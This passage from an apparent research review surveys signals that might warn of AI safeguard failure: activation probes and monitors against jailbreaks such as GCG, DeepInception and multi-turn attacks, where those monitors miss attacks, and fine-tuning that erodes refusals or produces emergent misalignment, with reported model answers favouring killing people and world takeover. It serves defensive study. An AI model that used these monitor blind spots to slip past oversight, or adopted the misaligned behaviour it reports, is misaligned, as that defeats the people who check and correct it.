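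SALO detects attacks whether or not they would succeed. Without a detector, Llama-3.1-8B already resisted 88 percent of the GCG attacks. If SALO flags 85 of every 100 such attacks, at most 12 of those flagged would have succeeded, and the model would have refused the other 73 or more anyway. The method also suits single prompts with an identifiable harmful word better than conversational attacks like Crescendo, where each message looks innocent.

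### Trends in entropy across a prompt

A different signal in the prompt comes from the model's uncertainty about the next token. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, converted the activations at a middle layer directly into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They then calculated the entropy at each position $t$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

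Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. For each prompt, the researchers calculated simple summaries, such as the mean and maximum, and measures of trend, including Kendall's tau, applied to the entropy itself, and "monotonicity", the share of steps on which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model.

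The comparison used three sets of harmful prompts and two sets of ordinary ones. Monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and 0.76 on Gemma-7b. Kendall's tau scored between 0.75 and 0.80 on all three. On one pair of datasets, mean entropy scored 0.67 on Llama, 0.89 on Qwen and 0.62 on Gemma, so its usefulness varied by model. Entropy also tended to fall over harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma.

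Nikolenko and colleagues also report that the variance of entropy was a weak signal. This result is not evidence against critical slowing down, because their variance measures how much entropy differs between the tokens of one prompt, while the theory concerns fluctuations around a stable state as a failure approaches. The study also had no safeguard failures to track, since the researchers did not check whether any prompt led to a harmful reply and used base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had not been trained to refuse.

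It is also unclear what the trend measures. When the researchers replaced the ordinary prompts with harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, the average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. A score below 0.5 means the harmless look-alikes tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful prompts. The researchers conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. Prompt length may also contribute, because it affects entropy. They leave a comparison with simple baselines, such as length and topic, to future work.

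### At the first token

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, seem to show a sudden loss of refusal as soon as they begin to write. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three such models, each with an ordinary chat model from the same family. DeepSeek had made the three by further training Llama and Qwen models on reasoning. At every token, the researchers projected each layer's activation onto a refusal vector for that layer, then averaged the results into a single score. The vectors came from the chat models, but steering along them also changed how often the two smaller reasoning models complied with harmful requests.

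The chat model and reasoning model in each pair had fairly similar scores while reading a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the chat model's score stayed high and the reasoning model's dropped. Over 100 harmful prompts, the gap widened by an average of 189 percent of the scores' typical size in the Llama pair, 100 percent in the larger Qwen pair and 20 percent in the smaller Qwen pair.

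The start of the reply affects what follows. When Yang and colleagues forced the Llama-based model to begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", its rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests fell from 37 to 4 percent. In the smaller Qwen-based model, it fell from 49 to 20 percent. Adding the refusal direction at the first token had a similar effect, reducing the rates to 7 and 15 percent.

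As a warning, though, the drop has two weaknesses. First, it comes as the reply starts, so it gives no lead time if the collapse is taken to begin at the first compliant token. It could give more lead time before the first harmful passage, since the model reasons first. Second, the drop may not distinguish replies that fail from those that don't. Most replies began with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including some in which the model eventually refused. Yang and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models, not failures with refusals, and they don't report how often the drop would cause a false alarm.

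The opening word may account for much of the drop. The score at this position comes from the activation of the first generated token, which is often "Okay" in a reasoning model and the "I" of "I can't" in a chat model that refuses, and different words have different activations. Yang and colleagues link the pattern to the habit of opening with an affirmative word. If the opening word explains the drop, the abrupt change comes from the text, and the model need not have lost a stable state.

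### While the model writes

Once a reply is under way, its activations can reveal a request that was hard to recognise in the prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, first mapped two regions of activation space, one typical of benign instructions and one typical of malicious instructions. For each generated token, they reduced the activation to a shorter vector $z$ and calculated its squared distance from the centre $\mu$ of each region, scaled by how widely the region spreads in each direction ($\Sigma$):

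$$d = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu), \qquad \text{risk} = d_{\text{benign}} - d_{\text{malicious}}$$

The risk rises as a reply moves away from the benign region and towards the malicious one. In one dimension, with the benign region centred at 0, the malicious region centred at 4 and a spread of 1 in both, the risk at position $z$ is $8z - 16$. It is −8 at $z = 1$, 0 at $z = 2$ and 8 at $z = 3$.

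Liu and colleagues tracked average scores during jailbreaks in three models. At the end of the prompt, the activations often overlapped with the benign region. They then drifted towards the malicious region, almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. The researchers attribute the difference to how robust each model is.

The monitor smooths the risk over several layers and recent tokens, and reacts when the smoothed risk stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. The language model itself then classifies the text so far as safe or unsafe. In tests with 12 kinds of attack on four models, the system reduced the attacks' average success rate from 52–75 percent to 2–10 percent. It typically intervened after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction.

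The second check accounts for much of the system's precision. On harmless prompts, the full system added a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent in Vicuna, compared with 18.4 percent for the activation signal alone. The judge alone, checking every 40 tokens, had the same false-alarm rate as the full system but added 750 milliseconds per reply instead of 190. The activation signal mainly saved time by showing when a check was worthwhile.

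The results do not show how early the alarms come. Liu and colleagues define the safeguards' collapse as the moment the risk crosses their threshold, and do not report when the text first became harmful. The drift may also reflect what the model has already written. A reply that explains how to do something harmful shares its subject with malicious instructions, so its activations would probably move closer to theirs as it becomes more specific. In that case the monitor would be detecting a failure that had already begun.

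Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, made the comparison that matters most here, between attacks that succeeded and attacks that failed. They used the model's scores for possible next tokens instead of its activations, and calculated a margin at every step:

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

The first term is the average score of the ten highest-scoring tokens from a list of compliant phrases, and the second is the same average for refusals. The data covered Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma under three attacks (GCG, DeepInception and a multi-turn attack), with 60 harmful requests for each pairing of model and attack. Of the 720 attempts, 39.6 percent succeeded.

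The margin separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.68 before the first token of the reply, and 0.77 when averaged over the first five tokens. These figures pool all 12 combinations of model and attack, whose success rates ranged from 5 to 80 percent, so a signal can score well just by differing between combinations. Within combinations, the average AUROC was 0.705 before the reply and 0.717 after five tokens. A simple search for refusal keywords scored 0.702. The margin was therefore only moderately informative, and most of that information was available before the reply began.

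Park and colleagues turned the margin into a rule that stops a reply if refusal has not overtaken compliance within five tokens. It cut the attacks' overall success rate to 13.1 percent and stopped no replies to plain harmless questions. But it stopped 46 percent of replies when harmless questions were wrapped in the same templates as the attacks, so it responds partly to the form of a prompt. A stricter version that also required a warning sign before the reply reduced that share to 12.6 percent.

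The rule also failed against the multi-turn attack, the one most relevant to long conversations. In all four models, the attack succeeded exactly as often with the rule as without it. This implies that refusal words had overtaken compliant ones within five tokens, even in replies that went on to comply. A monitor that relied on an early sign of refusal would have treated those replies as safe.

In Park and colleagues' study, activations gave no earlier warning than the output scores. They projected the activations onto a refusal direction and compared the result with the output-score margin. The projection and the margin moved together as expected in 10 of the 12 combinations, most closely in Llama, where the margin usually changed one token before the projection. That fits the explanation that the first sampled word changes the activations that follow.

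### Why the change looks sudden in some studies and gradual in others

*First Token Matters* and *TrajGuard* follow different signals over different kinds of steps. Their findings may therefore be compatible, even though refusal collapses at one token in *First Token Matters* and drifts away over dozens in *TrajGuard*.

| Study | Steps | Comparison | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Prompt tokens and layers | Harmful and harmless versions of a prompt | Strongest near the harmful word, then weaker |
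| Nikolenko and colleagues | Prompt tokens | Harmful and harmless prompts | Gradual trend |
| Yang and colleagues | Tokens around the start of the reply | Reasoning models and chat models | Sudden drop |
| Liu and colleagues | Reply tokens | Jailbroken and harmless replies | Gradual drift after a variable delay |
| Park and colleagues | Reply tokens | Successful and failed attacks | Varies with model and attack |

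Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose 100 replies each jump from safe to unsafe in a single token, the first at token 1, the second at token 2, and so on. Their average would rise steadily over the 100 tokens. The curves in *TrajGuard* are averages over many attacks, so they cannot show whether a typical reply changes gradually or suddenly.

The first token of a reply is a special case because the text switches there from the user's to the model's. If many replies open with the same kind of word, their activations will all shift at that position, and averaging across replies will preserve the jump. Later changes happen at different tokens in different replies, so averaging blurs them.

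The point at which successful attacks stand out most also varies by model and attack. Park and colleagues compared successful DeepInception attempts with all DeepInception attempts. In Llama, the successful ones stood out more during the reply than before it, while in Gemma they stood out more before the reply. An early alarm that suits one model may therefore come at the wrong time in another.

These curves cannot show whether refusal failure is a bifurcation, because none of the five studies measured how quickly its signal recovers from a small perturbation or tracked that signal over successive refusals in one conversation.

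### Probes in deployed safeguards

A company that runs a chat service has an easier task than a researcher who wants to predict failure, because the company mainly needs to catch harmful requests without interrupting legitimate ones. If a probe flags a harmful request that the model would have refused anyway, blocking the reply does little harm. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use systems in which a probe that needs little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a slower classifier, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026).

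*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattack requests. The researchers tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash using only user input, so any alarm came before the reply. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

Averaging scores across tokens is one reason a probe can miss harm in a long prompt. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 5 per token, and the other 9,950 tokens score −1. The average is −0.97, almost the same as if the passage were absent. A probe that takes the highest score would report 5, but every additional token gives it another chance of a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues prefer a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and uses the highest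 window score. When Gemini 2.5 Flash also checked the least certain 8 percent of cases, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. Attackers can weaken such monitors by adapting to them, and Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a linear probe that uses activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, with a 16-token window. When every system was set to refuse only 0.1 percent of conversations in the WildChat dataset, the probe resisted attacks almost as well as separate classifier models, and combining the two kinds of monitor gave better protection with less compute.

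Neither of these evaluations focuses on when the alarm comes relative to the first harmful text. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) does report this timing, for a probe that the researchers' company, Reflection AI, built for its model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a memory from token to token. The researchers divided long conversations between users and AI agents into chunks, such as a single request or action, and had another language model label each chunk as harmful or harmless.

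These detailed labels affected the timing more than an overall score would show. In one experiment, Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe either on labels for chunks or on a single label for each conversation, and scored both with a version of AUROC that considers only false-alarm rates up to 10 percent. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at recognising harmful conversations (0.958 against 0.947) but much worse at finding which requests were harmful (0.641 against 0.900).

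The final probe had a threshold intended to flag 5 percent of harmless conversations in validation. On new data, it flagged 5.4 percent of harmless conversations and 94 percent of harmful ones. The first alarms in the 2,828 harmful conversations came at these points:

| First alarm | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
| Within the first harmful chunk | 1,586 | 56% |
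| After the first harmful chunk | 795 | 28% |
| No alarm | 168 | 6% |

By this measure, the probe mostly detects harm as it happens. Some of the 279 early alarms probably came before the harm by chance, since the probe also flagged about one in 20 entirely harmless conversations. Others may be correct detections of harm that the labelling model missed. The researchers looked at flagged chunks labelled harmless in these conversations, and many seemed harmful.

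The table may still understate how often the probe gives a useful warning. A harmful chunk can be either a user's request or the model's output, so an alarm within the first harmful chunk can come before the model has written anything harmful. The published counts do not separate requests from outputs.

In a second test, which is more informative about refusal failure, Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam to check whether the probe would have flagged them. Of all attempts, 8.27 percent had succeeded, and 0.56 percent both succeeded and escaped the probe. Most alarms came before the model began its answer. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not have learned to avoid detection.

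These alarms preceded real failures and are the strongest evidence here that activations can give a practical early warning. But the replay contained only successful attacks, so we cannot tell whether the probe would also have raised alarms on similar requests that Beam refused. The probe was not trained to distinguish refused requests from granted ones, because harmful requests carried the same label in both cases.

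## Loss of safeguards during fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals before any conversation starts, even when the data are harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.7 percent to between 34 and 59 percent, depending on the random seed. After the same amount of training on maths word problems instead, the share was 0.3 percent.

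Fine-tuning resembles the yeast experiment more closely than a conversation does, because it takes many small, noisy steps and developers can save a checkpoint of the model after any of them. They can test each checkpoint thoroughly without disturbing training, and repeat the run with other random seeds. Even a short warning would be useful, because developers could return to an earlier checkpoint before anyone used the model.

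Fine-tuning differs from the yeast experiments in several ways. Training may not pull the weights back towards refusing, and the new data usually arrive all at once. The weights also start moving at the first step of fine-tuning, whereas the yeast populations had settled before the measurements began. An experiment that raised the share of harmful examples very gradually during training would match the theory more closely.

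### Emergent misalignment

Much of the research on sudden changes during fine-tuning concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model's answers to questions unrelated to code then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for teaching, did not change in this way.

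Emergent misalignment differs from refusal failure. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect. They concluded that such models mainly give harmful answers to harmless questions, while their answers to harmful questions stay largely the same. A signal that predicts emergent misalignment might therefore miss a loss of refusal. Emergent misalignment is still relevant here because researchers have used it to test a warning signal from the physics of transitions.

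### Spectral heat capacity

Hennick and Corlouer (2026) describe this signal in *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning*. The signal uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given example.

Before training, the researcher chooses a fixed set of $n$ examples. At regular intervals during training, the researcher records the loss on each one and keeps the latest $W$ measurements in a sliding window. If $\ell_i(t)$ is the loss on example $i$ at measurement $t$, and $\bar\ell_i$ is its average over the window, the covariance of two examples is

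$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t}\big(\ell_i(t)-\bar\ell_i\big)\big(\ell_j(t)-\bar\ell_j\big)$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of this matrix measure how strongly the losses fluctuate along separate patterns of joint movement. The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues:

$$\text{SHC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda\big)^2$$

The signal should rise before a new behaviour appears because a behaviour, unlike a memorised answer, affects many examples in a similar way. Training may begin to move the weights back and forth along the direction that produces the behaviour before they have moved far enough for the behaviour to appear. The losses on the affected examples then rise and fall together, even if their average has not yet changed, and one eigenvalue grows much larger than the rest.

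Suppose there are 100 examples, each loss has a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. One eigenvalue is then $1 + 99\rho$ and the other 99 are $1-\rho$, so the spectral heat capacity is $99\rho^2$. The table also gives the participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, which estimates how many patterns the movement is spread across.

| Correlation between losses | Largest eigenvalue | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
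|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 25 | 4 |

Hennick and Corlouer tested the indicator on four kinds of transition that they could reproduce and date. The first was learning in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically in detail. The second was grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later starts to solve new ones. The third was the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, and the fourth was emergent misalignment. They report that the indicator worked as an early signal in all four with essentially no tuning.

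It is unclear how early the rise appears. Howe (2026) points out in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* that the researchers gave no lead times, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with simpler signals. The researchers also knew when each transition happened before they looked for the rise, so the tests do not show that someone watching a live run would have recognised it in time.

### First-order and second-order transitions

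Physicists would expect a warning before some transitions but not others. They describe a system by its free energy, which the system tends to lower. In training, the free energy is roughly the loss minus a term that favours regions where many settings of the weights work about equally well.

A second-order transition is one that the landscape prepares by flattening. A simple case is

$$F(x) = \frac{a}{2}x^2 + \frac{1}{4}x^4$$

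The curvature at $x = 0$ is $a$, which is also the recovery rate, so recovery slows as $a$ falls to zero (critical slowing down). When $a$ is negative, the system moves smoothly away from $x = 0$ to one side.

At a first-order transition, the system changes from one minimum to another that has become deeper. An example is

$$F(x) = \frac{a}{2}x^2 - x^4 + \frac{1}{2}x^6$$

At $a = 1$, this landscape has equally deep minima at $-1$, 0 and 1. When $a$ is below 1, the outer two are deeper. The curvature at 0 is still 1 when $a = 1$, so a system that jumps at that point has not slowed to a standstill first. Hennick and Corlouer accept that slowing down gives no warning of such a jump.

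A first-order transition can come with a warning when noise is weak, because the system can stay in the old minimum long after another has become deeper. In the example, the old minimum disappears only at $a = 0$, and recovery becomes very slow as $a$ approaches 0. If noise carries the system over the ridge early, as in the two-valley landscape, the transition happens before this warning appears.

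Some transitions in training seem to be first-order. The weights wander until they reach a narrow valley in the loss landscape, then move quickly along it. Hennick and Corlouer argue that the spectral heat capacity rises as the weights turn into the valley, before the new behaviour becomes visible. In that case, the indicator detects a transition that has already begun inside the model. Developers would still have time to stop training, but the rise would not be evidence that a stable state had been weakening.

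Gradual learning can also raise the signal, even when nothing abrupt happens. Suppose the 100 losses fluctuate independently with a variance of 1, and all fall steadily by 3 within the window. The shared decline gives every pair of losses a covariance of 0.75, and the spectral heat capacity is about 56, more than twice the highest value in the table. Removing the trend first, as ecologists do, would solve this simple case, but not one in which the model learns gradually and unevenly.

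Chance also raises the spectral heat capacity when the window is short. With 20 independent measurements of 100 unrelated losses, it is about 5 instead of 0, as high as if the losses had a true correlation of 0.2. A reading is meaningful only when compared with a baseline from similar training runs.

The choice of examples limits what the indicator can detect, as Hennick and Corlouer acknowledge. If the examples are programming questions, the indicator might not change while a model loses its refusals. To detect that loss, the set would need harmful requests paired with refusals, and the developer would have to guess in advance which kinds of request matter. The same difficulty arose in Boerlijst and colleagues' ecosystem, where the predators collapsed but only the juvenile prey slowed down.

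### What a scored forecast requires

Howe's own experiments show how much the missing figures matter. Howe forecast the formation of induction heads, one of the four events in Hennick and Corlouer's tests, in 30 small models that differed only in their random seed. In every run, a simpler component formed first, an attention head that attends to the previous token. Runs that formed this head earlier also acquired the full induction ability earlier, in almost exactly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.977). The head formed a median of 975 steps before the full ability, or about 15 percent of training.

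The best rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. A high correlation between signal and event therefore doesn't show that the signal gives early warning, just as a high AUROC doesn't show this for monitors of single replies.

Howe also checked for false alarms by training models that could not acquire the ability, and at first found none. Howe then changed the artificial language so that the simpler component was useful for another purpose, and the alarm went off in all ten runs where the ability could not form. Requiring a behavioural sign at the same time removed these false alarms.

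Howe had also tried a different spectral indicator that, like Hennick and Corlouer's, needed no labels. In a first validation on grokking, it gave warning 34,200 steps ahead, but it failed when Howe tested it on new runs. It raised alarms in runs where the model never gained the ability, and it mostly responded to changes Howe had made to the training procedure. This failure does not count directly against spectral heat capacity, but that indicator's early results were similarly promising and it has not yet gone through such a test.

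### Hallucination before malicious behaviour

Behaviour that changes before safeguards collapse could also serve as a warning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of medical and mathematical data. They saved a checkpoint every two steps and had another language model score replies from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice. They report that hallucination rose 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour in the medical runs with misaligned data.

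Their more detailed figures suggest a lead shorter than 18 checkpoints. Hallucination jumped from step 2, and malicious behaviour began at steps 14 to 16, only six or seven checkpoints later. By step 20, the malice score had already reached 31 with the mild data and 47 with the strong data. Eighteen checkpoints would be 36 steps, so that figure cannot be the gap between the start of the two behaviours. It may compare later points on the two curves.

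In the maths runs, hallucination scores rose above 60 but malice stayed below 1, so an alarm based on hallucination would have been a false alarm in maths, one of the two subjects. Hallucination may also rise because of what the model is trained to produce. If the misaligned medical data contain wrong answers, a model that starts making up facts is learning its task, and the rise is not evidence that a broader change will follow.

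Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar order with insecure code. They trained 12 open models and counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code. This comparison separates emergent misalignment from the damage that any fine-tuning can do. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both random seeds, and three more showed it with one.

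In the seven runs with the effect, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. That checkpoint came at step 8 of 40 in one model and step 36 in another. Stopping early is a practical safeguard that doesn't require a theory of transitions. But having learned the task is a weak warning sign, because most of the models learned it and never became consistently misaligned.

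### How robust the effect is

*An Emergent Mirage* questions the stability of emergent misalignment and the signs of a phase transition reported in earlier work. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They also ran the sequence with the two kinds of advice swapped. At regular checkpoints, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

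Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect. At first, the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, and a second round of training on risky advice no longer misaligned it. This looked like hysteresis, meaning that the model's behavior depended strongly on its training history. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again, so the difference in length had produced the apparent hysteresis.

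They then looked for an abrupt turn in the path of the trained weights, which Turner and colleagues had reported in 2025. For each step $t$, they compared the direction from the current weights $v_t$ to those five steps earlier with the direction to those five steps later:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(v_{t-5}-v_t)\cdot(v_{t+5}-v_t)}{\|v_{t-5}-v_t\|\,\|v_{t+5}-v_t\|}$$

The measure ranges from −1 for a straight path to 1 for a complete reversal. It spiked around step 200 in the first round of risky training, but not in the later rounds, and the spike did not coincide with a change in misalignment. The size of the weight updates gave no consistent signal either.

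This is fair evidence that sharp turns in the weights are an unreliable sign of misalignment, but it comes from one model and mainly one data set. The comparison is also loose, because the spike appeared in a run that trained very few added weights, while the misalignment scores cited alongside it came from runs that trained more. Rao and colleagues did not measure spectral heat capacity, so their results do not refute Hennick and Corlouer. The results do weaken the fourth of Hennick and Corlouer's tests, because predicting a transition is weak evidence for an indicator when the transition's existence and timing depend on details such as answer length.

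Part of the apparent suddenness may come from how answers are scored. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if a judge rated its alignment below 30 out of 100 and its coherence above 50. If alignment ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, a drop in the average from 90 to 60 would raise the share below 30 from almost nothing to 2 percent, while an equal drop from 60 to 30 would raise it to 50 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that such rates depend on the judge, the cutoff and the questions, and that they can include answers that reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment.

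Other results suggest a more gradual change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment usually grew logarithmically as the loss on the training data fell. Misalignment could still rise quickly, because the loss can drop within a few training steps, but this relationship gives developers a smooth quantity to follow.

Some of the effect is predictable before training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the closer a question's activations were to those of the training data in the original model, the more malicious the answers became after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. This correlation is probably stronger than it would be for single questions, because it was averaged over groups of similar questions and taken from the best layer. Putting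 the same content into a different format, such as code instead of advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. These results can help predict which questions will draw misaligned answers, but not when the change will happen.

### Refusal during harmless fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues made the most relevant measurements for refusal, tracking an internal signal and harmful compliance together. They trained probes on eight original chat models to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. They read the activations at the last token of the request and at the last marker token before the reply. They measured separation by dividing the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests by the spread of the scores.

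At the end of the request, the separation stayed at no less than 97 percent of its original value in every version. Just before the reply, it fell to a median of 38 percent in the versions that had become at least 10 percentage points more compliant, and to 87 percent in the others. Fine-tuned models therefore still represented harmful requests as harmful while refusing fewer of them. This matches the finding by Zhao, Huang and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

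Cao and colleagues also tested intermediate checkpoints for 40 of the runs. The table gives medians, with the separation measured just before the reply.

| Training step | Separation, refusal later weakened | Separation, refusal kept | Rise in harmful compliance, refusal later weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 25 | 50% | 84% | 9 points |
| 50 | 46% | 85% | 18 points |
| 100 | 46% | 84% | 20 points |
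| 200 | 45% | 83% | 22 points |

By step 25, the internal signal had fallen by about nine tenths of its total drop, while compliance had risen by only two fifths of its total increase. In seven of the eight models, every run that ended with weakened refusal already had lower separation than every run that did not. A developer who had seen earlier runs of the same model could have used this difference to stop the runs that were going to weaken refusal. Unlike the tests of spectral heat capacity, this comparison includes runs in which the failure never occurred.

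It is less certain that the signal gives an earlier warning than the model's answers do. At the first checkpoint, compliance had already risen by 9 points in the runs that went wrong and had not risen in the others, so testing the answers might have distinguished the two groups almost as well as the signal did. Cao and colleagues did not compare the two methods. Checkpoints during the first 25 steps would show whether the signal or compliance changes first.

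The separation fell fastest at the beginning and then levelled off, unlike a stable state near a fold, which shifts slowly at first and then ever faster. A threshold explains more simply why behaviour changed later than the separation. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones averaged 1 in the original model, harmful requests had a median of 0.39 when fine-tuned models granted them and 0.62 when they refused. A request could therefore move a long way along the scale before the answer changed. But compliance doubled between steps 25 and 50 while the separation barely changed, so either many requests were already close to the threshold or something else was changing too.

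Fine-tuning on harmful data may leave less time for a warning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that when models were fine-tuned on just ten harmful examples, the internal structure behind refusal degraded quickly and in close step with the visible failures.

Any alarm would also need a separate threshold for each model. Some versions of Google's Gemma kept 42 to 50 percent of the separation and became at most 8 points more compliant. Versions of Qwen3-32B kept more of it, 57 to 76 percent, but became 11 to 20 points more compliant. A threshold high enough to catch the Qwen failures would have raised false alarms for those Gemma models.
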